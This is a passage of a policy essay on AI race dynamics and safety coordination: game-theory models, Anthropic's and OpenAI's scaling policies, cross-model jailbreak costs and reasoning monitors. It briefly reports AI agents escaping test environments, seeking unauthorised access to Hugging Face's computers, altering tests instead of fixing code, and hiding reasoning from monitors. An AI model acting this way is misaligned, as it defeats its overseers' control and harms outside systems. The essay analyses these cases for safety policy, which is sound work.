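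The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had been safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

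The cutoffs also depend on each player choosing either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. If players can switch partway through, one of them can choose Unsafe in the first round and then copy the opponent. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, this strategy wins the race by half a step at very little risk, so always choosing Safe is not stable in any of the three groups.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, but a disaster caused by one AI developer could hurt its competitors and the public as well. The participants were also playing for only a few pounds. Their behaviour is evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, but we cannot use it to estimate how often frontier developers would do so.

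Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans averaged 56%. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2% of the time. The results are therefore a poor guide to how AI agents, let alone human executives, would run a company.

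### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Cheap tools and trust would not be enough to ensure that everyone adopts a safety measure in a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that people too readily assume AI developers are in one. It considers two players, such as two companies or the United States and China, who each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. The winner of the race gains W, and the loser loses W. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI, and both players lose D.

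If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A player who builds while the other holds back expects (1 − p)W − pD. If this is positive, building is tempting even when the other player can be trusted to hold back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, a player who trusts the other to hold back prefers to do the same, and the game is an assurance problem. The threshold between the two games is p = W/(W + D). For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, this threshold is 10%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

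The objection is sound as far as it goes, and both the worked game and Fudenberg and Koh's model support it. But the essay's model also implies that a player whose rival is building does better by building too, unless disaster is certain, because the danger is the same either way and building gives the player a chance to win. The essay says that "the hard part is verification and assurance," and a released tool provides neither.

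It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author considers what happens if a misaligned AI built by the loser could cause one too. If that danger is large enough, each player does better by holding back even when the other builds, so self-interest alone produces restraint. This would be good news for unilateral safety efforts, but only if AI is very likely to go wrong.

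A good safety tool could also create the prisoner's dilemma that the essay argues against. Assume still that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that p is 15%. Two players who trust each other both hold back, and the risk is zero. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts p to 8%, each player is tempted to build regardless of what the other does. Both build, and the risk rises from zero to 8%. If they had not trusted each other, both would already have been building, and the same technique would have cut the risk from 15% to 8%.

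### Do developers spend safety gains on speed?

Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when they are better protected. In 1975, for example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, suggests that developers may already have responded in a similar way to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have released without it.

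The essay shows that the effect does not require competition. In its model, a single lab chooses how much capability, C, to deploy, given the amount of safety work, S, that others have done. The lab's probability of survival falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large. If the lab survives, it gets the value of C in addition to the value of life without AI.

Suppose that a lab survives with probability exp(−C/S), where C is the capability it deploys and S is its level of safety, and that life without AI is worth 1. When S is 2, the lab's best choice is C = 1, which gives it a 61% chance of survival. When S doubles to 4, its best choice is C = 3, and its chance of survival falls to 47%. The lab is better off because it has three times as much capability, but it is also more likely to destroy itself. With almost no safety work, it would have deployed nothing and been certain to survive.

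This result holds only if the lab can always gain more by taking more risk. If C cannot rise above 1, doubling the safety work raises the probability of survival from 61% to 78%, because the lab cannot use the improvement to raise C any further. In the essay's aviation analogy, early safety improvements probably led to more crashes, because many people would not fly until aeroplanes were fairly safe. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly. The essay leaves open whether AI is more like the early period or the later one.

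Competition gives developers more reason to trade safety for speed. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model of companies that can get better performance by accepting more danger. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems safer at little cost. Researchers explain it to every company and government, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before, because each company has used its new margin of safety to try to outperform the others.

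Companies that are already close to the highest performance they can reach at a reasonable price cannot go much faster in response to a safety improvement, so the improvement makes their systems safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already going as fast as they can. When companies are somewhat careful, a small improvement may just encourage them to take less care, and only a large one is sure to help. An improvement can raise the total risk in the model, but the group considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

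A cheaper safety measure may also free computing power that a developer can use elsewhere. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies a related change, a fall in the price of developers' inputs. It finds that the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. If performance improves faster, a company that saves money on safety may have good reason to spend it on making its model more capable.

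*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the effect could be. In its model, three labs compete to finish a period of rapid progress, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

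A cheaper safety measure leaves the labs' contest for the prize unchanged, and that contest accounts for most of a racing lab's resistance to delay. Gan asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, they would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over the period. A racing lab would require a cut of about 8.25 points: 0.25 to offset receiving its profits later, 0.5 because it counts only its own third of the harm, and 7.5 because of the contest.

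Gan examines the effect of better safety research by increasing how much labs learn from each month of it. The table compares the chance of catastrophe if labs keep their original speed, if they can speed up in response, and if a common rule sets their speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Original speed | Labs race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
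| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

Racing labs lose between 26% and 34% of the improvement by going faster, but the danger still falls in every row. When safety research is twice as productive, the labs are already spending as much computing power on capabilities as the model allows, so they cannot cancel any more of the gain. Modeling Cooperation makes a similar point about companies that cannot speed up any further.

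The probabilities are not forecasts. Gan takes the starting risk of 75% and the starting speed of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model race at that speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the contest accounts for less of the difference between racing and a common rule. Gan also fixes the share of computing power that labs spend on safety, so the model cannot show whether a lab would respond to a free tool by cutting its own safety work.

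In Gan's model, publishing capability research would end the race, but publishing safety tools would not. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, publication would slow them less, because labs publish late and keep some of their work private. The findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

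## Can one company's pledge stand in for mutual commitments?

A developer can also try to influence its rivals by making promises about its own conduct. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. Making a promise, like releasing a tool, requires nobody else's agreement. But a published tool lowers a rival's costs, whereas a promise only changes what the rival expects the developer to do.

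Such a promise may be an unconditional pledge, which applies whatever rivals do, or a conditional commitment, which depends on what they do.

### How a promise changes a rival's choice

In the earlier example, two developers must each decide whether to adopt a published safety measure, and each gets 5 if neither does. Suppose one of them makes a promise and the other believes it. The promise is either to adopt the measure in any case, or to adopt it if and only if the rival does. The table shows what the rival then earns from each choice.

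| Promise | Safety cost | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Conditional | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Conditional | 1 | 9 | 5 |

When the measure costs 1, an unconditional pledge is enough, because the rival then does better by adopting the measure too. The developer that made the pledge gets 9 instead of 5. A pledge can therefore benefit the developer that makes it, if the rival believes it and would rather adopt the measure than take advantage of the pledge. When the measure costs 3, the rival skips it and gets 8, while the developer that keeps its pledge gets 1.

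A conditional commitment works at both costs, because if the rival skips the measure, the developer will too. But the developer must be able to see what its rival has done before acting, and must keep its promise even when it would gain by breaking it. At a cost of 3, once the rival has adopted the measure, the developer gets 8 by breaking its promise and only 7 by keeping it, so a rival that works this out has little reason to believe the promise.

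Sanctions can solve this problem. If both developers have promised to adopt the expensive measure, each gains 1 by cheating, so any penalty larger than 1 deters them both. If only half of all cheating is detected, the penalty has to be larger than 2. If the measure costs 1, a developer that cheats while its partner complies loses 1, so no penalty is needed as long as each is confident enough that the other will comply.

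### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented pledge by a single company is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the policy's history. When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, no other company had a framework of this kind. It listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready.

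The pledge had an exception. In the original version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also press the American government to regulate the danger.

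Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching its own models, and that other developers would copy it. Each time a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade those developers and their governments to act. It expected that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

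Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and by March 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable, and some competitors introduced similar filters.

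We would expect this if the early safeguards were like the less demanding measure in the game. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic was judging its own policy and nobody knows what its rivals would have done without it. Publishing a framework is also much easier than stopping work on a model.

### The case for changing it

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. In the new version, Anthropic listed what it planned to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thought the whole industry should do. It called the second list "recommendations" and said it could not commit to following them on its own.

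Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective-action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others keep training and releasing models with weak protections, the careless companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

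Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic could take precautions itself on this evidence, but the evidence was too weak to persuade anyone else.

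Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the next safeguards looked far more expensive. RAND, a research organisation, has described a level of security intended to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. It considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

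The collective-action argument depends on two judgements. The first is that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused. If they would also pause because they believed Anthropic's pledge, the pledge was worth keeping. The second is that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition there. Both judgements could be right, but they favour the company's commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to examine them closely.

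The gap between the two lists is widest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work, have AI search the records for threats, test its models' alignment and start ambitious security projects. For the industry, it recommends that a developer show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also show that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model in this way. Anthropic can therefore carry out its whole plan and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

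### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on its competitors. They are in Appendix A of the policy, which has three clauses.

The clause on leading the field applies if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

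A company with a long lead can accept such a delay without being overtaken, because its rivals need time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, a leader facing a high enough danger slows down anyway, out of self-interest, until its rival catches up. The clause therefore matters most when the danger is too low to make a self-interested leader slow down but high enough to worry everyone else.

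The clause on careful competitors comes closest to the conditional commitment in the game. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it does.

A single careless competitor is enough to suspend this promise. If every developer adopted the same clause, none would have to act until the others had. An industry that was already careful would stay careful, because any company that fell behind would have to stop and catch up, but companies that were all careless could also stay that way without breaking a promise. A mutual commitment avoids this problem if it requires all the developers to start on the same date.

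The clause on "general upleveling" covers individual safety measures and applies even without a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's measure is significantly better than its own, and could introduce it at a similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match the result. Tool releases make this clause more useful because a published method is cheaper to copy. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while catching up.

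Neither clause requiring delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that takes few precautions, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the new policy. For that situation, the company has promised disclosure instead. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report that compares its safeguards with theirs and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

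### How firm are these promises?

The two clauses on delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

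In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of a twofold acceleration in progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

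On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a document for investors, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the announcement, because Anthropic has not published enough of them, and it told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications".

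Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it meets the threshold and also has either clear evidence that its competitors are well behind or strong evidence that they are all careful. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. Rivals cannot predict that judgement, so it is hard for them to base plans on the promise.

Anthropic can also change the text. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and two of those revisions altered the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The July version clarified that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much slower it would have been without AI. Anthropic had reasonable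 grounds for this, since it wanted to detect runaway acceleration and had found that difficult to define. But changing the threshold also changes when the promises in Appendix A apply.

The board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. But a competitor that began a six-month delay because of Appendix A would have no guarantee that the appendix would still be there when the delay ended.

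Penalties for breaking the policy are mostly internal or reputational. Staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. The disclosure is useful, but the company itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule.

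### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Some people thought so, and trusted Anthropic less as a result. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let its promise to pause seem more binding than it was. They agree that it gave this impression and did not correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, has acknowledged that its biggest change was dropping the implied promise to pause unilaterally.

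The main defence is that the exception had been in the text from the beginning and that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable after considering two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission that the promise was unrealistic.

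They also think the old policy discouraged honesty about capabilities. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. An admission has less serious consequences under the new policy. The November announcement is consistent with this, although it does not prove that Anthropic would have stayed silent under the old policy.

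Both versions made Anthropic's safeguards depend on its competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have started with strong safeguards and lowered them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or far behind. If every developer knew exactly what the others were doing, the two rules might often lead to the same result. But when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, only the old rule would have required it to keep strong safeguards. This is likely to be common, since developers keep much of their work secret.

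The change may also have deprived the industry of a warning. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective-action problem. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would not have the same effect. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less was lost than some other critics did. They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

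Williams and Freund's remedies show that a company can promise more without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic could, for example, commit to a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or require board approval for every release above a certain capability level. These steps would be a small burden compared with a pause. They add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, then by its own reasoning it must campaign harder for regulation.

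The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are far from adequate, as he believes, copying them does not make up for the race. Amodei accepts that a company at the front speeds up the field as well as pulling others towards better practices, but he thinks Anthropic's record shows that the benefits have been greater. They disagree largely about how good the best current safety practices are, so rewording a pledge would not settle it.

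### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has an exception similar to the one Anthropic removed. The framework sets out how OpenAI tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI introduced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

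OpenAI said that before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

In principle, such an exception could deter a rival from being careless. In the game, a developer that skips the measure alone gets 8, but it gets only 5 if the other then skips it too. OpenAI's conditions weaken this deterrent. It has said that it will not copy a careless rival completely or respond in a way that makes the world much more dangerous, so the rival could expect to keep some of its advantage. A threat to abandon safeguards can be more persuasive than a threat to relax them slightly, but the public would be much worse off if the company carried it out.

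Each company also decides for itself whether the condition in its policy has been met. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards under its framework if it wrongly believes a rival is careless, and stronger safeguards might never become obligatory under Anthropic's Appendix A if Anthropic fails to recognise that its rivals are careful.

### What a company can achieve by acting alone

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it stated in April 2026 that it remained free to do so whether or not its policy required it, and in November it did. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed a public release because its software for detecting misuse was not good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei said the delay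 could last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), likewise reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The delay is evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up time and revenue without an agreement, but weaker evidence that it will do so purely for the public's benefit. Over the summer, models from Anthropic and several competitors had escaped from their test environments, and some had broken into real computer systems. After that, a company could have wanted better safeguards simply to protect its customers and reputation.

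Amodei also relies on reputation to spread good practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, losing staff this way would be like a penalty for skipping the measure. At a cost of 3, a penalty of more than 1 would persuade a developer to adopt the measure if it expected its rival to, and a penalty of more than 4 would persuade it to adopt the measure alone.

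Reputation may often be enough reason for a company to adopt a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a report on a model's risks. It is less likely to outweigh what a company would lose by pausing for a long time. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect, but warns that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Amodei's account is the only evidence of how strong the effect is, and he has an interest in the strategy's success.

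Anthropic does not plan to make the largest sacrifices alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this stands to lose a great deal by holding back from automating research, the area where its own policy recommends the most caution.

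Amodei does make one promise that does not depend on competitors. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But only Anthropic can know what it believes, so a rival could not tell whether the condition had been met. Competitors could see the November delay once Anthropic announced it, but a company deciding in October whether to postpone its own launch had no promise that Anthropic would do the same.

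## Which safety measures fail unless rivals adopt them at the same time?

Anthropic postponed a release in November 2026 to improve its misuse detection. The delay kept a more powerful model from people who wanted help with a cyberattack, but they could still use models that were already available, including other companies'.

Some safety measures give most of their benefit only once every developer with a comparable model has adopted them. This is partly because people refused by one model can turn to a less protected one, and partly because the first company to adopt a measure may lose customers or time to rivals that have not. A practice that every company follows can also break down after a few drop it.

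### Misusers can choose the least protected model

Suppose five models are equally useful to someone planning a crime. Four block 95% of dangerous requests and the fifth blocks only 40%. A person who picks one model at random and asks once gets help 16% of the time, the average of four chances of 5% and one of 60%.

A person who can try all five models gets help unless every one refuses. If the refusals are independent, the chance of five refusals is 0.95⁴ × 0.40, or about 33%, so the person gets help about 67% of the time.

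Independence here means that when one model blocks a request, the next is no more likely than usual to block it. This is probably not quite true, because almost any model will refuse the most blatant requests. The weakest model alone gives the person a 60% chance of success. Trying all five models leaves that chance at 60% if the four strong models help only with requests the weak one would also help with, and raises it to 80% if no two models ever help with the same request. The answer must lie between those figures.

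A recent test shows how misleading it can be to assume that repeated attempts are independent. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 models, five times each. According to Phoenix Tech's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the most compliant model was MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, which helped in 44.2% of runs and helped at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each try had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 95%. Models from different companies probably differ more than repeated runs of one model do, so trying five models may come closer to what independence would predict.

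The table shows how the person's chance of success changes with the safeguards, assuming independence. The last row adds a sixth model that is as capable as the others and never refuses.

| Safeguards | Tries one model at random | Tries every model |
|---|---|---|
| Four block 95%, one blocks 40% | 16% | 67% |
| Four block everything, one blocks 40% | 12% | 60% |
| All five block 95% | 5% | 23% |
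| Four block 95%, one blocks 40%, one blocks nothing | 30% | 100% |

If someone tries every model, making the four best ones perfect barely lowers their chance of success, while bringing the worst one up to the standard of the others cuts it by about two thirds.

Real safeguards differ at least as much as those in the example. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way round a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5, for an attack that worked in every field tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6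 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

An attacker who can use any of the four models pays the lowest price. If SpaceXAI alone had repaired Grok, the attacker could have switched to Gemini and still paid less than $300. If SpaceXAI and Google had both matched the two strongest models, the price would have risen above $14,000. Each company's repair would therefore have been worth much more to the public if the other had made one too.

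FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that other frontier developers already use. Publishing these defences again would not help the weaker companies much, unless they lacked practical details that a tool could supply. However, the prices depend on FAR.AI's own attack software, and skilled attackers could probably find jailbreaks more easily.

Even developers that mean to fix the same weakness may do so months apart. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that when FAR.AI, which he leads, tells developers about a jailbreak, they listen but dispute how serious it is, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. If one jailbreak works on several models, attackers can keep using it until the slowest developer has blocked it.

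Strong safeguards still have some value when weaker models are available. FAR.AI points out that a refused attacker may settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of security staff while looking for another model. Suppose each refusal in the example carries a 20% chance that someone catches and stops the attacker. An attacker who tries the five models in a random order then succeeds 47% of the time instead of 67%. But an attacker who knows to start with the weakest model still succeeds 64% of the time. A public ranking of safeguards puts pressure on the companies at the bottom, but attackers can also use it to find the weakest model.

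The argument fully holds only if the models are also equally useful. If only one model can guide someone through a particular attack, its developer can prevent that misuse on its own for as long as its lead lasts. Once a rival catches up, the public's protection depends on the rival's safeguards too.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the filters and monitoring that a company applies to its own service, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall or repair downloaded copies, so it has to add any lasting protection before release.

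All 15 models in Arena's test had open weights, and on average they complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6%. A rate this low protects the public from people who use the model without modifying it, but not from someone who can remove its refusals. For that person, the open model is the one in the last row of the table.

An open model can weaken the protection provided by the best closed models even if it is less capable than they are. If it were capable enough for only half of the dangerous requests in the example, a person who tried every model would succeed about 84% of the time. An agreement on misuse that left out the developers of capable open models would therefore achieve much less than readers might expect from the number of companies signing it.

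### Customers can switch too

Safeguards that stop criminals also hinder legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026 and about 57% in early November.

If a model refuses a biologist's harmless question, the biologist can ask a rival's model instead, and a criminal can do the same with a harmful one. The company with the strictest safeguards then loses customers, while some of the people it meant to stop get help elsewhere. If every company were equally strict, none would lose biologists to the others, but the biologists would have nowhere to get an answer, so joint adoption can spread bad safeguards as well as good ones.

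Better technology can reduce this cost. A filter that can more accurately tell a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner drives away fewer customers, so a company has less to lose by using it first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. Releasing a more accurate filter could lead more companies to adopt safeguards than releasing a stricter one.

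Other measures slow down the first company to adopt them. SL5 is the strictest of a set of standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a company focused on safety should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would rush it. For current models, it recommends a lower level, SL3, mainly to stop criminals from stealing weights that might then spread widely.

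Security also resembles misuse safeguards in that a thief who wants any highly capable model can attack the company that guards its weights least well. But a company that secures its weights protects its own most valuable property, so it has a stronger reason to act alone on security than on a filter that mainly protects other people.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read both this reasoning and the model's actions. If a coding agent writes that it will alter a test instead of fixing the program, the monitor can stop it before it does.

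Such checks are part of what UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning text helps only as long as it reflects what the model is going to do. A model could start writing reasoning that people cannot follow, or do more of its thinking without writing it down.

Preventing this may reduce a model's performance. A developer might have to reject a training method that improves the model's results but makes its reasoning less informative, or accept slower answers because the model writes out more of its steps. A developer that does this alone has to sell a slower or less capable model than its rivals.

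Whatever its rivals do, the developer can still catch more of its own agents' mistakes and find out more easily what went wrong after an accident. For some companies, these benefits may be reason enough to adopt the measure. Others may value them less, especially if the accidents they fear would mostly hurt other people.

An example with invented numbers shows how the practice can then end after a few developers abandon it. Five developers all keep their models' reasoning readable. Each loses 1 unit by doing so, plus 1 more for every rival that has stopped, because a rival with a faster model takes some of its customers. The developers value readable reasoning differently, and each stops when its loss exceeds the benefit.

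| Developer | Benefit | Rivals that have stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

A stops first because it would stop even if everyone else continued. That raises the cost for B, which stops too, and the others follow in turn. The other four would have continued if A had, and a penalty of just over 0.5 on A would have been enough to keep all five going. If B's benefit had been 2.5, only A would have stopped, because B would have continued without it.

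Restoring the practice is much harder. Once all five have stopped, a developer that resumes alone gives up 5, which is more than even E would accept. The penalty that would have kept A from leaving is now far too small to bring it back. If all five resume on the same day, each gives up only 1, and everyone except A is better off. A joint promise is therefore easiest to keep if developers make it before the first of them leaves.

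UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This could be happening simply because models are more capable, so the finding does not show that competition is the cause. The cause matters because published research can fill gaps in knowledge but cannot assure developers that their rivals will also make sacrifices for oversight.

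In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days trying to gain unauthorised access to the computers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One developer could follow this principle without the others, but it would face the disadvantage in the earlier example until they did the same.

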